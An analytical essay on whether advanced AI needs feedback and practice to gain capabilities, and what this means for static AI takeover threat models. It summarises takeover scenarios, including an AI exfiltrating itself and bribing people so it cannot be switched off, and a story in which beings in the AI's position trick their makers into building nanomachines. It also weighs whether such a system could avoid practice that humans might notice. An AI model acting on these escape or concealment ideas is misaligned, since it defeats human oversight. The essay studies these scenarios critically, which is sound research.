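# Whether Advanced AI Systems Need Experience, Feedback and Correction, and What This Means for Assumptions of Superhuman Capability

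## How AI systems learn, and what counts as feedback

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI start from a system that can do what no human can, and can do it on the first attempt. The feared outcome is a takeover, in which one or more AI systems gain control that humans cannot reverse. Critics reply that every known skill came from practice, failure and correction, and that these arguments leave out how the system learns. The strength of this reply depends partly on how current systems acquire their abilities and at what stage they receive information about success and failure.

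### From text to a released model

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. Training is the stage in which the weights change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of general-purpose AI and its risks, describes training as a sequence that costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system.

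Developers first pretrain the model, running it over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. At each point in a text, the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm compares this prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights to make that token a little more probable.

The algorithm is gradient descent, and a toy case is small enough to follow by hand. Take a model with a single weight, w, that converts yards to feet by multiplying. The right weight is 3, but training starts at w = 1, and the only training example is that 2 yards make 6 feet. A standard measure of how wrong the model is, the squared-error loss, is here ½(2w − 6)². The slope of this loss, or gradient, is 2(2w − 6): it gives the direction and the rate at which the loss changes as w grows. Each step moves the weight a fraction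 of the way against the slope. With a fraction of 0.1, the rule is

new w = w − 0.1 × 2(2w − 6)

and the first four steps run as follows.

| Step | Weight | Prediction for 2 yards | Error | Change to the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.000 | −4.000 | +0.800 |
| 2 | 1.800 | 3.600 | −2.400 | +0.480 |
| 3 | 2.280 | 4.560 | −1.440 | +0.288 |
| 4 | 2.568 | 5.136 | −0.864 | +0.173 |

Each step removes 40% of the remaining error, and after ten steps the prediction is 5.98. The change is always proportional to the error, so a model that made no errors would learn nothing. A language model has billions of weights, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true next token. It still learns by the same cycle of attempt, comparison and adjustment. If feedback means information about the result of an attempt, and correction means changing later behaviour because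 feedback showed an error, then pretraining is correction throughout.

After pretraining, models go through post-training, part of which is imitation of good examples. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a grader scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour what scored well. The grader may be a person, a model of people's preferences or, for mathematics and code, a program that checks the answer. If a model makes eight attempts at one problem and gets two right, the average score is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, each right attempt then counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, and the algorithm makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less so. The model isn't shown where a wrong attempt went wrong. This is much less feedback than the model gets from a text, which supplies the correct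 answer at every token, but it concerns the model's own attempts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models larger.

Developers then deploy the model, which means building it into a product with a chat window, web access, filters and other software, and releasing it. The weights normally stay fixed during deployment. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights. One reason for keeping the weights fixed is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of new training to overwrite what the model learned earlier. Another is security, since users could otherwise teach a public model whatever they liked.

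Fixed weights are still the norm in late 2026. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, describe a model as "trained once and frozen", but report an exception. They gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its graded answers to practice problems in mathematics. They blocked gradient descent and let the model run itself up to 20 times per session. Its best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 new problems. However, five of the eight main sessions ended with no edit, and smaller models of the same family either made none or broke themselves. The Rio Times, in *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), found no independent replication and pointed out that every session began again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The experiment removed the usual training algorithm but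 still gave the model feedback, in the form of graded answers.

### Feedback after training

Continual learning means lasting gains in competence from experience after release, without the loss of earlier skills. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions that researchers in this field used to make: learning happens in a dedicated stage before deployment, the weights carry its results, and gradient descent on data from outside drives it. Recent systems depart from each of these, so it helps to ask whether feedback reaches a system in training, within a single task, or across tasks after release.

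Within a single task, a model learns mainly from its context window, the text it is currently reading. A user who shows a model five sentences in an invented code, each with its translation, can often get a correct translation of a sixth. This is in-context learning, which *Context Collapse* (2026) defines as learning from examples in the input without updating the weights. Feedback in the narrower sense also comes through the context window. A model that writes a program can run it, read the error message and try again, and on a long job it can keep notes on what has failed. Its weights do not change, but its later attempts differ because its earlier ones went wrong, which is correction by the definition above.

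The resemblance to training may extend beyond behaviour to the underlying computation. *Learning without training* (2025) analyses a simplified network that reads a series of worked examples, and shows that their effect on its output exactly equals that of one step of gradient descent on the same squared-error loss as in the yards-and-feet case. This proves that such a network can do this under restrictive assumptions, but not that a commercial model does anything similar when it reads a long document.

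A model loses what it picks up from text in its context once that text is removed. Hou and colleagues distinguish lasting changes to a system from extra computation on one query, such as trying several answers and keeping the best, which can improve that answer without changing the system. Feedback can carry over from one task to another only if it is stored.

The oldest way for an AI system to learn from use is a new round of training. Developers collect users' complaints and logs, fine-tune the model and release a new version. A faster way is to leave the model unchanged and give it an external memory, a store of notes that the software around it can search. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced a feature of this kind called "dreaming", which reviews an agent's past sessions on a schedule for patterns such as recurring errors. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new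 dreaming feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, it reads an existing memory and up to 100 sessions, removes duplicates and outdated entries, and builds a new memory from the rest. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a Google method that changes the model itself. In an offline "sleep" phase, the model moves what it took in during use into its long-term weights, then rehearses on data it generates. Google published the method as research in October 2026 and has not shipped it as a product.

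An AI system can hold what it learns in its weights, its context window or external memory. Hou and colleagues rank the weights as taking the most resources to change and being the most stable in recall, the context window as the quickest to change and the least stable, and external memory as somewhere in between. Whether external memory and context can substitute for changes to the weights is still disputed.

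### Having a skill and being quick to acquire one

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that a machine's skill at one task can reveal little about how it would cope with a different one, because developers can reach any level of skill at a given task with unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge. People take skill as a sign of a good learner because they are used to judging humans, and an adult who plays chess well must once have learned the game. Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge and one needs ten rounds of a new game to play as well as the other does after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition, though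 both are equally skilled.

Chollet's formal set-up also separates the two. An "intelligent system" interacts with a task, receives scores and feedback, and produces a "skill program", which he calls "a frozen version of the system's task-specific capabilities". In his example, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the network it produces is the skill program. By this definition, a released language model would be a product of intelligence more than an example of it. Language models don't fit the definition perfectly, though. Chollet lets a skill program have working memory and adapt within its task, but a language model can also adapt in context to tasks that nobody named during training.

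He does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of general AI, warns that his is so closely tied to a particular class of abstract puzzle that its benchmark may measure aptitude for those puzzles. This is a fair objection to the benchmark, but the distinction between skill and the speed of acquiring it still holds.

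Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, drew a similar distinction the same year for a different purpose. In a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, he observes that people call a child intelligent for what the child can learn and an expert intelligent for what the expert can do (Drexler, 2019). He imagines an expert who takes a drug that prevents her from forming new long-term memories. She could still solve hard problems in her field, and nobody would call her stupid. AI developers routinely separate learning from performance in this way. Each released version can be a fixed piece of software, and a model that learned through rewards keeps performing after the rewards stop. Learning can also take place outside the copies in use, when developers pool the experience of a great many copies, train on all of it at once, and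 send every copy the result.

Chollet would reserve the word "intelligence" for the ability to learn new skills, while Drexler thinks the word causes trouble because it covers both that ability and competence. Both properties matter for arguments about takeover, because competence determines what a system can do at release, and speed of learning determines how well it handles things its training left out.

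### Static threat models

Drexler traces the confusion to the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition covers only competence. An argument that begins with such a machine is a static threat model, meaning a risk argument in which an AI system's abilities are taken as given, with no account of how the system acquired or corrected them.

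> An AI system is far better than any human at breaking into computers and persuading people. It copies itself out of its developer's data centre and uses persuasion and bribery to get money and equipment, and soon no one can switch it off.

The same story with a history reads differently.

A developer trains a model for months on hacking exercises in closed test networks, where a program scores each attempt. The model becomes excellent at finding the kinds of flaws the exercises contain. On its first live network, it sets off an alarm that no test network had. The outcome depends on whether the model can work around the alarm during the task, whether later copies receive a record of the failure, and what the defenders do in the meantime.

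Static premises are common, but they are seldom the whole argument. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* restates the standard case before looking for gaps in it. In the standard case, superhuman AI prevails either through "ultra-powerful capabilities" in areas such as technology design and scheming, or by gaining those capabilities through a cycle of self-improvement. The first route is static because it takes the capabilities as given. The second gives them an origin but doesn't specify what feedback the cycle would use.

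A static model can also be sound. Anyone can predict that a strong chess engine will beat them without knowing how its makers built it. That history matters when the engine has to do something other than play chess. Some critics think this literature contains too little learning, but in a later essay, *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, Drexler complains instead that safety writers assume advanced systems will keep modifying themselves in use, even though developers can train and test a system first and then deploy it unchanged.

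### Three questions in one

To ask whether advanced AI needs experience, feedback and correction is to ask several things at once:

- Did the capability arise through feedback?
- Does applying it to something new require fresh feedback?
- Must that feedback come from the physical or social world?

Hardly anyone disputes that present AI systems gained their capabilities through feedback. Pretraining corrects a model's prediction of each token, and reinforcement learning scores its attempts. The dispute is over where feedback has to come from and whether systems need fresh feedback on new tasks. On the first question, one might argue that predicting recorded text is not experience, because the model does not act in the world or face consequences.

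The yards-and-feet model shows why it is hard to say in general when a system needs fresh feedback. Once its weight is close to 3, it converts 7 yards to about 21 feet, although it only ever received feedback on the number 2. Given 7 metres, it also produces about 21, but the right answer is nearly 23, and nothing in the model distinguishes the two cases. It is often unclear whether a new task is more like converting another length in yards or converting a length in metres until someone checks. The need for feedback can also be a matter of degree. A commenter on *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, a January 2025 post that criticises AI stories for leaving out learning and error, suggests that more "knowing-that" reduces the failures needed to reach "knowing-how", since schools and books would otherwise be worthless. Even if this is right, some failures may remain, and it matters how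 many there are and whether anyone notices them.

The source of feedback is a separate question, because tasks differ in what can check the results. A program in a data centre can check a proof or run code, but no program can yet certify that a new drug is safe in patients or that a particular official will take a bribe. Someone who believes that every new task requires fresh feedback may still expect an AI system to acquire dangerous skills in private, if simulators and automatic checkers can supply enough of it. Someone who believes that only the real world can supply that feedback may be just as worried, because they think a capable enough system would need very little.

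## The view that reasoning can replace experience

Some writers on AI risk think that a capable enough system would need hardly any feedback on a new task. They think people rely on trial and error because they reason slowly and make poor use of what they see, and that a better reasoner could work out from a little evidence what humans learn through repeated failure. If they are right, a static threat model that assumes superhuman skill on the first attempt may leave out very little.

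### Three frames of a falling apple

The best-known case for this view is *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most influential proponents of the idea that superhuman AI could kill everyone. The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one roughly every second, each growing brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. The changes look synchronized only from Earth, so most people take them for a message in binary. The changes stop after a month and a half. The 4,194,304 bits form a grid of 512 by 256 cells, with 32 bits in each cell.

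Scientists then have ten years to think. Two theories remain: the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it is a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change according to fixed local rules. To guard against theories that fit only with hindsight, people show gifted students the first 32 rows and check how well their models predict the other 224. When a second grid arrives, its first 128 bits rule out the leading automaton theories. Scientists substantially revise the equations of motion after the third grid, but learn little from the fourth, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

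The grids turn out to be frames of a video, and humanity is in the position of an AI system whose makers are slow and not very bright. The humans work out their makers' psychology, talk their way onto the makers' internet, read their physics papers and trick someone into mixing vials that grow into tiny machines. From the makers' first attempt to talk, this takes three days for them and half a billion years for the humans, a speed advantage of about 60 billion to one.

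Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

Three is the smallest number of frames that can give an acceleration, since one gives only a position and two add only a speed. With frames a tenth of a second apart, a dropped apple has fallen 0, 4.9 and 19.6 centimetres. It falls 4.9 centimetres in the first interval and 14.7 in the second, a gain of 9.8. A fourth frame, at 44.1 centimetres, shows the same gain again, so it adds little, much like the fourth grid in the story.

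Yudkowsky accepts that finite data limits what anyone can infer. On average, one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how probable they are. Even so, 20 fully informative bits could single out one hypothesis among a million. If a physical theory fits into a one-kilobyte computer program, a single grid has 512 times as many bits as the theory. Much of the grid is repetition, so the true margin is smaller, but the limit on inference could still be far above anything humans achieve.

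### What the story takes for granted

The argument depends on an enormous amount of thinking per bit of data. In *That Alien Message*, a whole civilisation works for ten years on each frame. The argument also depends on the data having a simple underlying order. Yudkowsky says that "the physics of our universe is not that complicated in an absolute sense", and notes that the mathematician Riemann had invented the geometry for general relativity before Einstein needed it.

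Some evidence suggests that programs can recover simple laws from records of motion. According to Science Focus' *Would a modern computer be able to derive the equation E=mc2*, a program at Cornell University derived Newton's second law and the conservation of momentum from data on a swinging pendulum in 2009. In 2018 an "AI physicist" at MIT worked out the laws of several simulated worlds from the motion of a bouncing ball. Both are modest versions of what Yudkowsky imagines, and in both the researchers had picked a system in which little else was happening.

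The pseudonymous blogger titotal, who has a doctorate in computational physics, argued in a 2023 response to the apple passage that that choice matters a great deal. He grants that the first few images carry a lot of information. From two views of a slightly turned apple, an AI system could guess that it was seeing a solid, three-dimensional object, because the middle of the red patch shifts more than its edges. After that, the amount of new information in each frame drops quickly, and the 2,001st frame of the same fall adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

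The video contains no evidence that masses attract each other. Two apples falling side by side do not visibly approach each other, because the pull between them is a few trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder, by titotal's estimate. Henry Cavendish measured such a force between metal balls, but he needed a delicate balance, a ball of about 160 kilograms and a case to keep out the wind.

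Simpler theories fit the video just as well, such as that the ground exerts a constant force on everything, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Yudkowsky's yardstick is Solomonoff induction, an idealised reasoner that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express and halves a hypothesis's starting weight for each extra bit of program. If "things speed up downwards at a constant rate" takes 100 bits fewer than a law of universal attraction plus an unseen planet, the shorter theory starts with about 10³⁰ times the weight of the longer one. More footage of the apple never narrows that gap, because both theories predict the same frames. titotal also reveals that the apple and grass he shows his readers are computer graphics, produced by software that contains no Newtonian gravity.

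Yudkowsky claims only that the reasoner would think of general relativity. This is more plausible than it sounds, since Einstein himself started from the fact that nobody in a closed spaceship could tell acceleration from gravity. But thinking of a theory is much easier than knowing that it is true, and building something that relies on the theory requires knowing that. Here titotal has the stronger argument. He agrees that an AI system with the same information could find the laws of physics far faster than humans did, but he argues that it would still need the experiments.

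The scientists in the story also rely on feedback. They predict each new frame and drop the theories that get it wrong, including one of the two leading theories after ten years. They learn by watching rather than by practice, because for a long time they can't act on the other universe.

### Ruthenis's argument

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, turned this into a general argument in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He disputes the belief that some skills can come only from practical experience.

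1. A heuristic, or rule of thumb, records a correlation: in this environment, with this goal, that action tends to work.
2. The correlation depends only on the environment's structure, E, and the goal, G. Anyone who knows both can therefore compute the heuristic, h = f(E, G).
3. Believers in practice want a third input, a set of trials that show how various actions turned out. But E already determines how they would turn out, so the trials add no information for someone who knows E.
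4. Practice is useful, then, only because it reveals E, and there may be other ways to find that out.
5. A superintelligent system would have far more capacity for abstract reasoning than people have. It could therefore enter a field it had never trained in, such as social manipulation or nanotechnology, and succeed at the first try.

Roulette shows the strength of the middle steps, because reasoning about a bet takes less effort than learning from spins and gives a more accurate answer. A European wheel has 37 pockets, 18 of them red, and a bet on red pays even money. Anyone can work out, without spinning the wheel, that the gambler loses 1/37 of the stake on average, or 2.7%. A gambler who instead estimated the average return from 1,000 spins would have a typical error of about 3.2% of the stake, and might well conclude that the bet was profitable.

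Ruthenis gives two reasons why people think reasoning can't replace experience. Practice is often the most efficient way to learn how something works, since people seldom know the rules in advance. Human brains also run habits faster than they reason, so a person who tried to win a brawl by deliberate thought would lose. He thinks both reasons depend on efficiency and on how human brains work, and need not hold for an AI system. He adds that even humans can't rely on practice alone, because they have had some success in fields where failure kills. That is true, but it doesn't show that reasoning can replace experience, because people can sometimes learn from failures in these fields without risking lives. Parachute makers, for example, can test their designs by dropping dummies.

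### Noughts and crosses

His main example is noughts and crosses, or tic-tac-toe. Ruthenis says that someone who had forgotten the game and heard the rules again would see at once that the centre is a pretty good opening move because it keeps the most options open. They wouldn't need to play a single game, even in their head. The centre does lie on the most winning lines, with four of the eight, compared with three for a corner and two for the middle of a side.

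Working the game through to the end, again without any trials, shows that every opening leads to a draw with perfect play. The first player can force a win after four of the eight possible replies to a centre opening, and after seven of the eight replies to a corner opening. The corner is therefore the better opening against an opponent who replies at random. The quick judgement was slightly wrong, and more reasoning corrected it, as Ruthenis would expect.

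Real opponents don't reply at random, however, and the rules of the game don't determine how they do reply. If most people answer a corner opening with the centre, the only safe reply, the advantage disappears. The environment in the example seems fully known only because the example leaves out the opponent, who is part of it. To learn how opponents play, someone has to watch them or read accounts by people who have. Social manipulation, one of the fields where Ruthenis expects success at the first try, depends almost entirely on how the other person responds.

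Chess is also a tiny game. Its rules fit on a page and determine the best moves in every position, yet nobody can carry out the calculation. Chess programs became superhuman partly by playing millions of games against themselves. Those games held no information that was not already in the rules, so on Ruthenis's account they should have been unnecessary. They were useful because they replaced an impossible calculation with a feasible one. A commenter under his post makes a similar point about mathematics, where experience should in principle be superfluous but mathematicians still build their intuition by trying things out. So step 3 is right about information but leaves out the computation needed to use it. Correcting this helps his wider case more than it hurts it, because a system can practise this way privately, inside a computer.

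### When the structure is hidden

The sharpest exchange under the post is about the assumption that the reasoner knows E. A critic calls the argument a straw man, because people who insist on experience accept the value of theory but say it needs some contact with reality, even in deadly fields. The critic thinks pure thought may be enough for toy problems, or where people already know what kind of solution will work, but not where the situation is too messy to simulate or depends on fine physical details. The critic also notes that Ruthenis names no major physical technology that was developed without practical trials.

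Ruthenis admits that he should have dealt with hidden structure, and he responds with the example of a rocket. He argues that engineers could in principle get a rocket right on the first launch without ever building a prototype. They could run small experiments, including ones that involve nothing like a rocket, until they knew all the physical laws relevant to the design. Engineers don't work this way, he says, because it is "severely cost-ineffective in most cases".

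This answer accepts that reasoning can't replace observation, since someone still has to run the experiments. But it still distinguishes learning a structure, which means finding out how something works by any means, from practising a task, which means attempting it and adjusting after each result. Suppose the roulette wheel is slightly tilted, so that the ball favours one side. The calculation from the 37 pockets is now wrong, and thinking more about fair wheels won't correct it. A gambler could discover the tilt by losing money for a month, or by using a spirit level without placing a bet. Someone who can't get near the wheel and has no record of its results couldn't discover the tilt.

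The distinction matters for safety because practice at a dangerous task is easier to notice than study of its parts. A laboratory that measures how fuels burn, for example, gives little sign that a rocket will follow. Ruthenis was partly disputing the belief that an AI system would have to experiment at length before it could do anything drastic, which would give people many chances to stop it. But he concedes that the indirect route is expensive. If it costs human engineers so much that they almost never take it, an AI system with limited money and equipment would have the same reason to build a prototype and test it instead. His reply shows that a first-try success is possible in principle, but gives little evidence of how often attempting one would be the practical choice.

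Other commenters doubt that indirect knowledge could ever be complete enough. One uses the example of a worn pinball table to argue that a clever system can reduce the number of experiments it needs, but not to zero. Ruthenis replies that existing data may already contain answers that people have not extracted, as happened with protein folding. Another commenter points out that small errors add up over a long plan. If a planner is 95% likely to be right about each of 20 independent steps, the whole plan has about a 36% chance of working. A planner that notices a mistake at step six can change the rest of the plan, but it is then relying on feedback.

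A commenter who sides with Ruthenis thinks that how much practice each field requires is an empirical question, but he considers it futile to investigate this in order to set bounds on a superintelligence. That makes this part of the view hard to test. If results about existing reasoners can't count against a claim about a hypothetical one, they can't count for it either, so the pendulum program should be given no more weight as evidence than the pinball table.

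### Patterns without meanings

Another objection to the falling-apple claim is that a reasoner can find every pattern in a set of data and still not know what the data are about. For example, a file of 1,209,600 bytes might record the air pressure in a spacecraft once a second for two weeks. Without documentation, the same file could also be read as 604,800 pairs of readings from two sensors, or as 302,400 longer numbers from one. The unit might be kilopascals or pounds per square inch, or the numbers might be raw counts from an instrument, which nobody can convert into pressures without the instrument's calibration table.

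Defenders reply that patterns in data can reveal a lot. The scientists in *That Alien Message* find the width of their grid because the message begins to repeat itself, approximately, at the 16,385th bit, after exactly 512 cells of 32 bits. The same method works on an unlabelled photograph. Neighbouring points tend to have similar colours, so one can try every width and keep the one that makes neighbours most alike. But a mirror image has exactly the same similarities between neighbours, so the method can't distinguish left from right.

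Interaction can settle such questions when more data of the same kind often won't. Programmers who want to understand an unknown file format typically enter a known value, such as a particular date, into the software that writes it, then save the file and look for the bytes that changed. This small experiment gives them information they might never get from passive study of the file.

This objection seems right about inferring physics from a bare stream of numbers, but it is much weaker when applied to the AI systems that people worry about, which start from humanity's records. A language model has been trained on manuals for common file formats and textbooks on physics, and its developers choose how to present new data to it. titotal himself says that no real system would be nearly as constrained as the one in his essay. Even in Yudkowsky's story, the humans make their decisive progress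 after they reach the makers' physics papers, and they learn far more from the makers' experiments than the makers did.

Those records come from experience. A calibration table exists because someone exposed the instrument to a known pressure and wrote down the reading. An AI system can use the table instead of repeating that test. If nobody has calibrated the instrument, the system must calibrate it or get someone else to do so.

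## The view that skill comes only from practice in the world

Other writers think that most skills are like the case of the uncalibrated instrument, where no record contains what a system would need to know, so it has to make attempts, fail at some of them and adjust. If they are right, a system that does something superhuman for the first time must already have practised something very similar. A static threat model would then leave out the period in which people could have watched it fail.

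### The incompetence gap

The LessWrong post *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, by juggins, bases this view on four claims. First, the part of intelligence that people care about is know-how, the ability to do things, and facts matter only insofar as they help with that. Second, know-how comes from trying and failing. Third, there is always a harder task, however skilled a system becomes. Fourth, skill at one task carries over to others only up to a point.

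Together these claims imply what juggins calls an incompetence gap, the distance between what a system attempts and what it does reliably. Suppose a system succeeds reliably at tasks up to difficulty 7 but attempts tasks up to difficulty 10. Its failures fall between 8 and 10, and it learns from them. A year later it may be reliable up to 12 but attempting tasks up to 15, so the gap is the same size at a higher difficulty.

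The post's example is an AI system that is brilliant at mathematics but has only nineteenth-century data about physics. However well it reasons, it would still have to make the observations that later physicists made. The historical evidence for this is mixed. Nineteenth-century astronomers had already measured a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain, and general relativity later accounted for it. A good enough mathematician might have found the theory and checked it against that published measurement. But nobody identified the neutron until 1932, or the splitting of the uranium nucleus until 1938. The builders of the atomic bomb had to know how many neutrons each split releases (about two and a half on average), because a chain reaction dies out unless at least one of them splits another nucleus. A system with only nineteenth-century data could not look up that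 number or calculate it.

A commenter under the post doubts that such limits matter in a conflict, pointing out that Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained an error, yet humans, who make such errors, easily dominate chimpanzees. A commenter under another LessWrong post, *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, imagines an AI system that matches 10 trillion unusually smart people, each thinking at 100 times human speed, and argues that it would be far beyond humanity without knowing everything. Both commenters are right, because the incompetence gap compares a system's abilities with its own ambitions, not with anyone else's abilities.

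juggins largely agrees. In replies to commenters, juggins says that wiping out humans would not stay in a superintelligence's gap for long, and that its fallibility makes it more dangerous, since it might also kill everyone by accident while attempting some very advanced physics. The post's real target is the story in which an AI system goes from less capable than people to nearly omnipotent while doing nothing but quietly gaining abilities. juggins expects companies to release the systems in between, and expects those systems to get a lot wrong in public.

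Another commenter suggests that a dangerous plan might need only one of 100 simultaneous first attempts to succeed. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. But attempts by one planner are rarely independent. If all 100 rely on the same false belief about how people will react, they will all fail.

The argument is weakest on how similar practice must be to the task. An experienced airline pilot can fly a type of aircraft for the first time with passengers aboard, after practising for it only in a simulator. Test pilots had to fly the real aircraft before anyone could build that simulator, so somebody practised in the world, but not the airline pilot. juggins accepts that skills generalise within limits, and the argument against success on the first try is weaker if those limits are wide.

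### Reed's five steps

Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, tries to show that they are tight for AI systems. He argues against the expectation that AI will become superhuman at everything soon after it can do AI research by itself. One of the people he argues against is Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, whose *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives a chance of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved. Reed doesn't dispute that AI research may soon be automated, but he disputes, in five steps, that this would soon make AI superhuman at everything.

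1. A system cannot get good at most things without practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data that their models would need for this practice.
3. Learning more from each example will not solve the problem, because for most tasks the relevant examples do not exist.
4. Simulations and synthetic data will not solve it either. Automated researchers cannot judge success at a task they do not yet understand, and some data come only from dealing with a market whose participants have preferences that nobody knows.
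5. The data for superhuman skill at most things other than coding will therefore appear only as companies deploy AI throughout the economy.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed thinks a system improving itself in an isolated data centre would raise its test scores without gaining the skills the tests are meant to measure. He points out that on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

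Reed bases the first step on how uneven models' abilities are and on how companies improve them. Mechanize, a firm that supplies training environments, describes each environment as a week's work by one engineer to fix one failure in a leading model. Reed takes this as a sign that skill transfers poorly from one task to another. It is some evidence, but companies might pay for targeted training even if skills transfer fairly well. The method also need not be slow. A thousand engineers working at that pace would fix about 50,000 failures a year, and an AI system that had mastered software engineering could take over much of their work, at least where it could tell whether a fix had succeeded.

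Reed's examples of what models can't do are weaker. He says that they consistently lose at noughts and crosses, and that Anthropic's model Claude writes compellingly about the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. He gives no scores and doesn't say which version of Claude he means. He kept both examples when he recorded the essay as a podcast in August 2026, without testing newer models, so they don't establish a lasting weakness. The examples also fit his argument poorly. A model may well play badly when it answers from memory, but one that can program could improve at either game without being deployed. It can write a short search that never loses at noughts and crosses, and because Dominion's rules are public, it could write a simulator and play thousands of games against itself.

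### Text about a task and a record of doing it

The second and third steps seem odd, since language models have read more about almost every occupation than any person could. Reed replies that most of this text is the wrong kind for learning the work. A newspaper's chess column might say that White attacked too early, while the record of the same game begins e4, e5, Nf3. Learning to continue the column makes a model good at sounding like a chess columnist, whereas continuing the record requires it to choose a move, so predicting the text is the same activity as playing the game.

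According to Reed, the internet holds descriptions, commentary and advice about most work, but no record of the steps people took. Coding is his main exception, because the text programmers leave on sites such as GitHub is the work itself. Nothing similar exists for raising money from investors, winning a knife fight or negotiating with Yemen's Houthi movement. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, progress in AI coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks AI companies are in that position for most tasks.

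This explanation of why coding is special seems only half right. Coding also suits reinforcement learning, because a computer can score a model's own attempts. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without chess columns or records of human games. A system without records can't imitate people, but it can still practise if something can score its attempts. Other fields have records but no way to score attempts. Governments have released thousands of diplomatic cables, many of which record negotiations step by step, but no program can tell whether a different offer would have ended a war.

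The exception may also be wider than Reed allows. His argument requires an AI system that can do all of AI research but is still poor at most other things. A commenter under the Alignment Forum post *Full automation of AI R&D probably yields a large speed up* doubts that such a system is possible, because full automation would require systems that are at least reasonably good at making significant advances in general. AI research includes tasks as different as fixing a bug and choosing which experiment deserves a month of scarce computing time. If the commenter is right, either the automation of AI research will come later than Clark expects, or it will bring more general ability than Reed expects.

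### Whether companies can buy the practice

Reed concedes in a footnote that an AI company could collect the missing records by building factories and paying the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. He still thinks progress would depend on how fast the company could involve itself in the real economy, partly because of the cost. His concession makes the fifth step much weaker, because a company could pay for the data without waiting for customers to adopt AI.

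Companies are already paying to create such records. *Automation's Asymptote*, from the investors' newsletter MBI Deep Dives, endorses Reed's argument but also directs readers to Mercor to see which skills AI developers are currently training into their models. It puts spending on automating office work at about a trillion dollars a year. At $50 an hour, that would buy 20 billion hours of labour, which is within Reed's guess at the amount needed for coding without the internet. By that estimate, the industry could afford to create the records for one skill as broad as programming, but not for dozens.

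Whether it would need dozens depends on how much different kinds of work have in common. One reason for pessimism, given in the Substack newsletter Wyclif's Dust, is that learning to be a good plumber takes very different practice from learning to be an actuary. One training run can cover both in text, because text puts them into the same format. The newsletter draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, which people reveal in what they do but cannot write down.

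A reader who replied to Reed on the Effective Altruism Forum is more hopeful, and cites grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to get new examples right long after it has memorised its training examples. The ability to generalise might therefore jump at some point instead of growing a little with each new set of data, though the reader admits that nobody knows where that point is. Researchers first observed grokking in small networks that learned arithmetic puzzles, where the new examples were further cases of the same puzzle, so it provides little evidence about whether a system trained on one trade would suddenly become good at another.

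The same reader makes the better point that deployment doesn't have to reach the whole economy at once, because some industries, perhaps including online software services, are easy to enter and could cheaply supply a great deal of feedback. The reader accepts that deployment is necessary but makes it sound much less laborious than Reed does. Reed has a partial answer, which he credits to Herbie Bradley, whose posts influenced the essay. Once AI takes over some tasks, people rearrange their work and the remaining tasks change, so last year's recordings may not show how to do this year's job.

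AI systems could also produce records themselves. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* considers what happens when AI discovers a new technique for building AI, on which there are no textbooks, blog posts or code. A system could generate millions of worked examples of the technique and train on those. Forethought thinks this would make each step take longer but wouldn't stop progress from accelerating, because each new technique would add roughly the same delay. This is a good answer for AI research, where a computer can run the technique and measure the result. It's harder to see how a system could generate worked examples of winning an election, because it would first have to know which campaigns would win.

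### Preferences that do not exist until people act

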